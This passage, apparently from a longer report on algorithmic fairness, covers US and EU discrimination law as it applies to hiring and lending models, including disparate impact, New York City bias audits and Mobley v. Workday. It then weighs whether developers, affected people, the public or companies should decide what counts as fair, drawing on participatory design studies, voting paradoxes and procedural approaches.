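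The claim about incentives is plausible, because a company that fears lawsuits could easily use fairness software to tune a model until its ratio reached 0.80. But the New Haven case is weak evidence that the law compels this, because the city lost. Employers also face legal pressure not to favour a group to improve their numbers, since doing so risks a disparate-treatment claim.

The statute's wording also causes difficulties for the Justice Department. "Business necessity" is an odd phrase for something merely convenient, although the department's opinion cites older cases that read "necessary" loosely. The opinion also relies partly on *Wards Cove*, a Supreme Court decision of 5 June 1989, for its reading of the law on alternatives. But in the 1991 act, Congress told courts to apply that law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the decision. The department can reply that the relevant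 passage of *Wards Cove* repeats a 1988 Supreme Court opinion, though only four justices joined that one.

### Whom the opinion binds

The opinion doesn't bind courts, states or private individuals. According to National Law Review, it binds only the EEOC, which asked for it, though other agencies have also acted on it. The federal personnel office removed references to the 1978 guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*.

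Job applicants can still sue under Title VII, but they will get little federal help. In September 2025, the EEOC stopped investigating complaints based solely on disparate impact, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. This is a sharp change from April 2024, when the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* warned that automated systems could discriminate because of unrepresentative data or flawed assumptions.

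The two sets of EEOC guidelines that the opinion criticises have different statuses. On 29 June 2026, the commission voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, which described when employers could consider race or sex to correct an imbalance. Employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on the 1979 guidelines as a defence, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). Two Supreme Court decisions that allow some voluntary affirmative-action plans still stand, as Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* notes.

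The commission also plans to rescind the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. By October 2026 it had sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. A related proposal would end the duty to keep records showing how selection procedures affect each group. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026) explains that existing requirements stay in force until the commission completes each rulemaking, and that no agency can remove disparate impact from Title VII. If the guidelines are rescinded, courts can still compare selection rates, and some states have adopted the guidelines as their own.

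State laws differ widely. Illinois has added disparate-impact protections to its human rights law, effective in January 2027, and New York and New Jersey strengthened theirs in late 2025, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *The State of Employment Law*. According to JD Supra's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules*, New Jersey's rules cover software that screens applications or analyses faces, and an employer can break them by ignoring a less discriminatory alternative. Texas's AI law, by contrast, requires intent to discriminate, and disparate impact alone is not enough to prove it, according to National Law Review.

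A company that hires in both Illinois and Texas could therefore be liable for a model in one state but not the other. This may change, because a 2025 executive order told the attorney general to determine whether federal authority overrides state disparate-impact laws, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* (2026).

### New York City's bias audits

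New York City was the first US city to require bias audits of hiring software. Since July 2023, employers there may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The calculation is the same as in the four-fifths rule, except that for tools that produce scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

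The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool. It doesn't require the auditor to check whether the tool predicts job performance, and it doesn't cover age or disability. It applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found reports from 18 and notices from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer that posts nothing might not use the kind of tool the law covers, or might have decided that its tool isn't covered.

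The city has done little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had received only two complaints in two years, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. When the department reviewed 32 companies, it found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

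The law also gives employers a reason not to publish their ratios. A low ratio would help a rejected applicant with the first step of a disparate-impact case, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500. Later violations cost up to $1,500 each, and each day counts as a separate violation, but these larger fines matter only if somebody enforces the law.

### Colorado, California and Workday

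Colorado's more ambitious 2024 AI act would have required companies to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions about, for example, jobs, loans and housing. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones, and let people correct their data and ask for human review.

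California's civil rights regulator applied existing law to hiring software in rules that took effect in October 2025. An employer can be liable for a tool's disparate impact, and it must keep the tool's data for four years. The rules don't require bias testing, but a court can consider whether the employer tested, how well it tested and how it responded to the results. This gives employers a reason to test before anyone sues. From January 2027, separate privacy rules will require many businesses to tell people about automated decisions and, in some cases, let them opt out.

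*Mobley v. Workday* concerns who is responsible when an employer buys a model. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through companies that used Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, which replied that it was not the employer.

In July 2024 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, let the disparate-impact claims continue. She reasoned that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had given it the job of rejecting candidates. In May 2025 she allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

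The Justice Department's opinion may matter less to this case than to most because the collective action relies on a separate law against age discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left that law aside because the Constitution treats age differently from race. Developers therefore still have a strong reason to check how their models treat older applicants, which New York City's audits do not cover.

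### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU law distinguishes *direct* from *indirect* discrimination, which roughly correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can justify such a rule if the rule has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are "appropriate and necessary". This *proportionality* test is stricter than the convenience standard the US Justice Department proposes.

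*CHEZ* (2015) concerned an electricity company in Bulgaria that hung its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, too high for residents to read. Elsewhere it hung them at about 1.7 metres. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this as a legitimate aim but told the Bulgarian court to consider whether less harmful methods would work. Even if none would, the harm to residents could still be excessive compared with the benefit. A hiring model could fail for the same reason if it does too much harm for what it achieves, even if it is useful and nothing could replace it.

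No statistical threshold settles an EU discrimination case. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court considered a British rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, a ratio of 0.89, which would pass the four-fifths rule. The Court said these figures alone did not appear to show indirect discrimination, but a smaller gap might if it persisted for a long time. When the case returned to Britain, the judges found that the gap had persisted and counted as evidence of indirect discrimination, but that the government had justified the rule.

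Courts can also find indirect discrimination without any statistics. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell reviewed the case law and concluded that judges decide case by case which groups to compare and how large a gap is too large. They suggest that developers publish conditional demographic parity figures as evidence and leave the judgement to the courts. No EU discrimination law names the bias-transforming metrics they favour.

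Separate cut-offs are legally risky in the EU too. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that could give a university post to a qualified woman over a better-qualified man. The Court had previously allowed employers to prefer women when candidates were equally qualified, as long as the employer considered each person's circumstances. Accurate statistics do not necessarily justify different treatment either. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on their average risks.

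The AI Act adds duties for developers and users of high-risk systems, including risk management, human oversight and the data and record requirements described earlier. This year's amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Discrimination law applies to these systems in the meantime. The Act doesn't specify a fairness metric or an acceptable gap.

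### What the law leaves to the builder

Employment law settles some debiasing choices fairly clearly and barely touches others:

| Choice | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Use race or sex to score applicants | Illegal, with narrow exceptions for sex | Illegal, with narrow exceptions |
| Set separate cut-offs by race or sex | Banned for employment tests | Usually direct discrimination |
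| Compare results between groups | Legal, and required in New York City | Legal, with limits on sensitive data |
| Redesign a model before use to reduce a gap | Allowed under *Ricci*, but the 2026 opinion creates doubt | Generally allowed, and may be necessary to justify the model |
| Equalize error rates | Not required | Not required |
| Choose the outcome to predict | Employer's choice, if it can justify the result | Employer's choice, if it can justify the result |

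These answers don't automatically apply to other uses. For example, a hospital may have good medical reasons to include sex in a diagnostic model, and the ban on separate cut-offs for employment tests doesn't cover that model.

The law gives the least guidance on how much accuracy to give up. Suppose an employer has two models that predict job performance equally well, but women's selection rate is 70% of men's under the first and 85% under the second. The employer would struggle to defend using the first under Title VII's third step or the EU's necessity test. If the second model were two percentage points less accurate, the Justice Department would let the employer reject it, while an EU court would weigh the lost accuracy against the harm to women. No statute sets a number for that comparison, so the employer has to choose a model without knowing whether the choice is lawful, and may find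 out only in court.

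## Should developers, affected people or the public decide what is fair?

Developers, the people a machine-learning system affects and the wider public each have some claim to decide what is fair, but each claim has a serious weakness. Developers know what the system can do, but nobody elected them. Affected people experience the harm but seldom have the power to stop it. The public has democratic authority, but a majority can use it at a minority's expense. Developers and the organisations that use their systems currently make most of these decisions, within the limits that legislatures and courts set.

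### What developers decide now

A developer who builds a model for a lender chooses what the model predicts, which groups to compare, which fairness metric to use and how large a gap to tolerate. The lender then sets the cut-off and decides what happens to the people the model flags.

Even choosing which groups to consider involves judgment. Xiang (2024) points out in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* that national censuses divide people into different ethnic groups and that some countries refuse to collect data on race, so a developer working across borders has no standard list to adopt. Choices about data can also leave people out before anyone picks a fairness metric. In 2012 a Boston start-up released an app that used phone sensors to find potholes. Fewer people in poorer neighbourhoods had smartphones, so the data understated the potholes there.

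The choice of metric is wide open. *I think this is fair* counts 109 proposed fairness metrics, more than 20 of them in wide use, and reports that nearly half of existing studies on reducing unfairness rely on just one. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) adds that developers have no clear guidelines for choosing a metric and no agreed standard for the gap. Two common rules of thumb are the four-fifths (80%) rule and a limit of 10 percentage points on the difference between selection rates. They can give opposite verdicts:

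| Approval rates | Ratio | Difference | 80% rule | 10-point rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 12% | 0.60 | 8 points | Fails | Passes |
| 95% and 80% | 0.84 | 15 points | Passes | Fails |

A developer who picks one of these rules decides whether the lender's model counts as fair, perhaps without telling anyone. Boufaied and colleagues found that teams often documented their fairness requirements inconsistently or not at all, so an outsider may not be able to learn who made the choice or why.

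### What gives a fairness claim authority?

Skirpan and Gorelick (2017), in *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning*, argue that anyone who calls a system fair is claiming an authority that may not be legitimate. They propose that the developer must justify the chosen definition of fairness for the particular context, and that affected people must have a way to accept or dispute it.

They also separate three questions: whether it is fair to build the system at all, whether there is a fair technical approach, and whether the results are fair. In their view, researchers had worked almost entirely on the last two. One of their examples is Facebook, which sorted teenagers by signs that they felt "insecure" or "worthless". Academics had already published models that predicted mental health from social media posts, and their peers had accepted the work. Users objected when a company did something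 similar to them, and equal error rates for boys and girls would not have answered their objection.

A system needs more justification when its aim is more contested. Skirpan and Gorelick contrast a program that looks for tumours in scans, where almost everyone wants the most accurate answer, with one that predicts whether a convicted person will reoffend, where people disagree about the aim.

Their two conditions are easier to defend as a test of legitimacy than as a definition of fairness. A tumour detector that works equally well for everyone doesn't become unfair because the hospital has no complaints procedure. And a lender could still make unfair decisions even if it published its reasons and heard every complaint before rejecting them all. Skirpan and Gorelick can accept the lender case because they claim only that the conditions are necessary.

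### Experts

The argument for letting experts decide is that some questions about fairness have right answers. For example, when base rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect, a system cannot have both equal error rates and predictive parity, however people vote. Experts can also show people what a policy would do. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) describes how, in 2014, doctoral student Matt Kasman simulated a proposed change to San Francisco's school admissions that would have given local students priority over students from underserved neighbourhoods. His simulations showed that the change would hinder equal access to education, and officials rejected it.

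But the officials already wanted equal access. Kasman could tell them which policy served that goal, and had no special authority to say how to weigh equal access against letting children attend a school near home.

Technical knowledge doesn't produce a neutral answer either. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, studied infra-marginality, the problem that error rates can differ between groups because the groups themselves differ. They recruited people with some knowledge of machine learning and asked them to rate the fairness of imaginary cancer-detection models. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three models trained on both:

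| Model | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Both groups at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Original difference kept | 88% | 78% |

Participants preferred the models that treated the races equally when the separate models were equally accurate or when participants had no information about them. When the separate models differed, participants gave the highest average rating to the model that kept the difference. Its lead over the averaged model was statistically significant, but its lead over the first model was weaker.

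Participants' ratings also depended on how much training data each race had. If the race with the better results had more data, the ratings of the three models did not differ significantly. If that race had less data, participants mostly favoured keeping the difference, perhaps because they concluded that the disease was harder to detect in the other race.

The preference for keeping the difference is odd, because the first model is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that people treated the original figures as a reference point. Participants may also have doubted that 88% was achievable for Race B. The evidence is thin, since only 85 of the 380 people who started the survey finished it and passed the quality checks. But if a few numbers about the starting point can change what technically trained people call fair, whoever chooses which numbers to show has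 considerable influence.

### Affected people

People affected by a system's decisions may know things that nobody else does, and others are poor at guessing what they want. Mengchen Dong and colleagues surveyed more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain about AI in welfare decisions, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025). Participants chose between waiting longer for a human decision, for example eight weeks, and getting a faster AI decision with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongful rejection. Many would accept slightly less accuracy for a shorter wait, but benefit recipients were clearly more reluctant than others to accept AI.

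The researchers also asked each group to predict the other's answers. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust AI, even when they could earn a bonus for guessing correctly. Recipients predicted the other group's answers more accurately.

An average can hide this disagreement. About 20% of the American sample received benefits. If 60% of non-recipients and 30% of recipients accepted an AI system (invented figures), 54% of the whole sample would accept it. A government could then truthfully report majority support for a system that 70% of recipients rejected.

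Affected people may also ask for different protections. The 26 lay participants in *I think this is fair* wanted to check many features that discrimination law doesn't protect, and they allowed smaller gaps between groups than experts usually do.

One of the most thorough attempts to give affected people control was at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff chose where each donation went, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping 23 people, drawn from staff, donors, volunteers and workers at recipient organisations, to design an algorithm for these choices. Fifteen of the 23 completed every individual session.

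Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and the date of their last donation. A program learned from the answers how much weight that person gave each feature. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and those who finished then picked the model that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.

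For every new donation, each person's model ranks all possible recipients. The system combines the rankings with the *Borda rule*, which gives the last of *m* options 0 points, the second-to-last 1, and so on up to *m* − 1 for the first. On average, participants gave 46% of the voting power to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. A staff member sees the top twelve results and makes the final choice.

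Lee and colleagues then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations:

| | Staff's actual choices | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = all get the same, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas, without longer journeys. Participation doesn't fully explain the more even spread, because choosing recipients at random reduced inequality even further, to 32. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that participants' values made a difference, since random choice did not produce it. These results come from a replay of old records, so they don't show how donors and volunteers would have reacted.

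One employee had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short journeys, but learned through the process that many did not. However, one volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing that the staff's models gave little weight to poverty and access to food.

Even in this careful project, the people who eat the food had no vote, though they had the most at stake. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally knew nothing about how the donations worked and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, so workers at the recipient organisations represented them. Nearly all the participants were white.

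A model of somebody's preferences can also go out of date. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) calls such preferences a "snapshot" and reports that in one project, many participants' priorities had changed a great deal by the end. People's answers can also depend on how they are asked. One manager at 412 Food Rescue favoured poorer areas when she wrote general rules and shorter journeys when she compared particular cases.

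Participation can help marginalised communities challenge unequal power, as *Power to the People?* (2022) argues, but only if they can change the result. Amsterdam's recipients' council objected to the fraud model but could not stop it. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation with no tangible outcome may wear people out. If they stop attending, an organisation can cite their absence as proof that nobody objects.

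### The public

A public decision has a kind of legitimacy that a developer's decision lacks, because everyone subject to the rule has a say in it. Some researchers have therefore tried to find out how ordinary people define fairness.

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) showed online workers the true outcomes of ten imaginary people and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms, then asked which algorithm was more discriminatory. Each worker answered up to 20 such questions. A program chose the questions to find out which of four definitions of fairness best matched the worker's answers. Demographic parity best matched the answers of 80 of 100 workers when the algorithms predicted crime and 73 of 100 when they predicted skin cancer.

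The result depended partly on what the screen showed. In a smaller test that also displayed the gap between groups under each definition, demographic parity matched the choices of 17 of 20 people in the crime scenario but only 9 of 20 in the cancer scenario. The question probably matters too, since "discriminatory" may direct attention to how many people in each group an algorithm flags, which is what demographic parity measures. When Srivastava and colleagues asked which algorithm was morally preferable, and let the algorithms differ in accuracy, people gave more weight to accuracy and less to equality as the stakes rose.

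Other studies found different preferences. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2018), people generally preferred to divide loan money in proportion to applicants' repayment rates. If one applicant had a rate of 80% and the other 20%, the first would get four-fifths of the money. Some answers changed when the researchers mentioned the applicants' race. In *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025), participants compared a model's predictions with surgeons' decisions. For race, they gave a weight of 0.14 to a criterion resembling demographic parity, compared with 0.44 for one resembling equalized odds and 0.42 for one resembling calibration. These studies used different tasks and options, so they don't strictly contradict one another, but they make it hard to claim that the public shares one definition of fairness.

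The wording of a survey question may affect answers less than its subject and who is answering. Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021), in *Who Gets What, According to Whom?*, asked 747 Americans to choose which of two imaginary people should get a service. They varied whether the question mentioned fairness and whether it involved giving the service or taking it away. Wording had a significant effect in three of eight comparisons across four services, all about tuition grants or relief from mild pain. It had no significant effect on decisions about housing or life-saving treatment.

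Respondents' choices depended heavily on the service. They favoured older people for housing and pain relief, and younger people for tuition and life-saving treatment. Democrats also gave almost 10% more to fellow Democrats, and Republicans about 5% more to fellow Republicans. Respondents mostly ignored race when a profile stated it, but they penalised criminal records, and Hannan and colleagues found that this brought racial inequality into their choices. A system trained on these answers would reproduce that inequality with the public's apparent approval.

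Majorities may also refuse a remedy that a minority wants. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, ran two experiments with 1,193 people. Participants of every political leaning and identity approved of algorithms that treated groups alike and condemned ones that favoured historically privileged groups. They disagreed about algorithms that favoured historically marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated these as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives rated them as badly as discrimination. In bail decisions, racial minorities and the dominant racial group disagreed in the same way.

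Lima and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised. Telling participants that the system was historically unjust did not change their views of these algorithms, so more information may not lead the two sides to agree.

*Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Societal Resources* (2021) asks whether systems that learn from people's preferences might perpetuate injustice. A case from the early 1960s suggests that they could. A kidney centre in Seattle had too few dialysis machines and let a committee of mostly lay people choose which patients to treat. *Life* magazine reported in 1962 that the members considered patients' income and church attendance, so an algorithm trained on their choices would have favoured patients who were well off and went to church.

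### Companies that set values for everyone

A single company decides how a general-purpose chatbot treats different groups of people in millions of conversations. The argument for letting the company decide is consistency. If it publishes a policy, users know what to expect and critics can check whether the model follows it. The danger is that a few employees settle moral disputes for people in many countries who can't vote them out.

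Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how its Claude models should behave, illustrates both points. The version published in January 2026 lists values for the model to weigh when deciding how to respond, including equal and fair treatment of all individuals and, separately, protection of vulnerable groups. These can conflict, for instance when an employer asks for help with a recruitment scheme that favours an underrepresented minority. The list doesn't rank them, so the model has to judge each case. Readers can see and criticise the lack of a ranking, but Anthropic decides whether to add one.

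Companies can let the public help decide what is fair. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The model they trained on the results showed less bias in a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. But the organisers chose whom to ask and how to turn the votes into training material, and people outside the United States had no say.

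People can contribute to a system without controlling it. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes systems that combine models from many contributors and argues that these contributors have a legitimate claim on how the result is used. The researchers acknowledge that they assembled and ran their own systems centrally, and suggest that the contributed models could vote, as in WeBuildAI.

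### Why averaging preferences does not settle it

A vote among all these people might look like a way out, but its result depends on the options. Suppose five people choose a criterion for the lender. Three prefer demographic parity to equalized odds and two prefer the reverse, so demographic parity wins. Then someone adds predictive parity to the list, and the group uses the Borda rule:

| | Three people | Two people | Total points |
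|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 1st (2 points each) | 3rd (0 points) | 6 |
| Equalized odds | 2nd (1 point each) | 1st (2 points each) | 7 |
| Predictive parity | 3rd (0 points) | 2nd (1 point each) | 2 |

Equalized odds now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about the original two options and nobody ranked the new one first. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore influence which one wins.

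Compromising between two definitions of fairness doesn't work either. In the earlier lending example, equalized odds meant approving 50% of group *a* and 68% of group *b*, while demographic parity meant approving 68% of each. Approving 59% of group *a* as a compromise would be unfair by both definitions. Approval rates would still differ, and error rates would now differ too, because the extra approvals would reduce wrongful refusals only in group *a*.

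Preferences can also come from the injustice that a policy is meant to correct. From 2011, San Francisco let families rank any of its 72 elementary schools and used an algorithm to satisfy their choices as far as possible. The district hoped this would make classrooms more diverse, but segregation grew worse, and in 2018 the school board voted to redesign the system.

Robertson and Salehi identify three mistaken assumptions behind collecting and combining people's preferences: that people have fixed preferences among the options, that these preferences capture all their needs, and that combining them shows what is best for the group. Parents choosing schools relied on friends for advice, and well-off white parents said their friends favoured a small set of schools. Families without a car could not choose a distant school that had no bus. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes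 in their own neighbourhoods, but they could not ask for that by ranking existing schools. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have stayed heavily segregated.

Robertson and Salehi think collecting preferences can still build trust among people with roughly equal power, as long as those people can also discuss the options and propose new ones.

### The procedural answer

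If people can't agree on a definition of fairness, they may still agree on a fair way to choose one. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed an influential version of this idea in 1997 for health insurers that have to decide which treatments to fund. They argued that people can accept such a decision as legitimate, even if they disagree with it, when the insurer publishes relevant reasons, allows challenges and has to follow these rules. Applied to the lender, the approach has four parts:

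- *Published reasons.* The lender states what the model predicts, which groups it compared, which metric and gap it chose, and which alternatives it rejected.
- *Appeal.* Applicants can challenge a refusal before a person who has the power to reverse it. They and groups that represent them can also challenge the metric itself, since an individual appeal can't show that a rule is unfair to a whole group.
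- *Periodic review.* The lender tests the model on recent applicants at fixed dates and reconsiders its choices.
- *A power to stop the system.* Somebody other than the team that built the model can suspend it.

The fourth part gives the others force, because an organisation can ignore people who are able only to read its plans and object.

This approach also gives each group the work it is suited to, so none of them has to produce a complete theory of fairness. Experts can work out the consequences of each metric, affected people can say which consequences are intolerable, and elected representatives can set binding limits on developers.

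Critics reply that a good procedure can still produce an unfair result. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls contrasts gambling with criminal trials. If people freely agree to a fair bet, any result is fair. In a trial, the right verdict depends on whether the defendant committed the crime, so a court that follows every rule may still convict an innocent person. If lending is more like a trial than a bet, publishing reasons and allowing appeals doesn't make a wrongful refusal fair.

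Procedures can also favour people who have time and confidence. Suppose the lender wrongly refuses 100 of 500 good payers in each group, and every appeal against a wrongful refusal succeeds. If 40 of those refused in group *a* appeal but only 10 in group *b*, the rate of wrongful refusals falls from 20% to 12% in group *a* and to 18% in group *b*. The appeals help 50 people, but the two groups' error rates are no longer equal. The lender could reduce this problem by reviewing a random sample of refusals without waiting for complaints.

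A right of appeal doesn't necessarily win people's trust either. In the British part of the welfare survey, telling participants that they could appeal to a human official raised their trust in the AI only slightly. Robertson and Salehi warn more generally that participation that seems democratic can be a "facade" when people can't contest how the system works.

Defenders can answer that these critics also need someone to decide which results are unfair. In Rawls's example of a trial, the court has a fact to establish, but people who know all the facts about a loan application still disagree about what decision would be fair. This answer is persuasive when the choice is between reasonable definitions of fairness, such as equalized odds and demographic parity. It is much weaker when nearly everyone agrees that a result is wrong, as with a system that favours a privileged group. In those cases,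 a ban makes more sense than a consultation.

Stopping a biased system may not make decisions fairer, because whatever replaces it may be biased too, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were. Whoever has the power to stop a system should therefore see the replacement's error rates first, unless the system is doing so much harm that stopping it can't wait.
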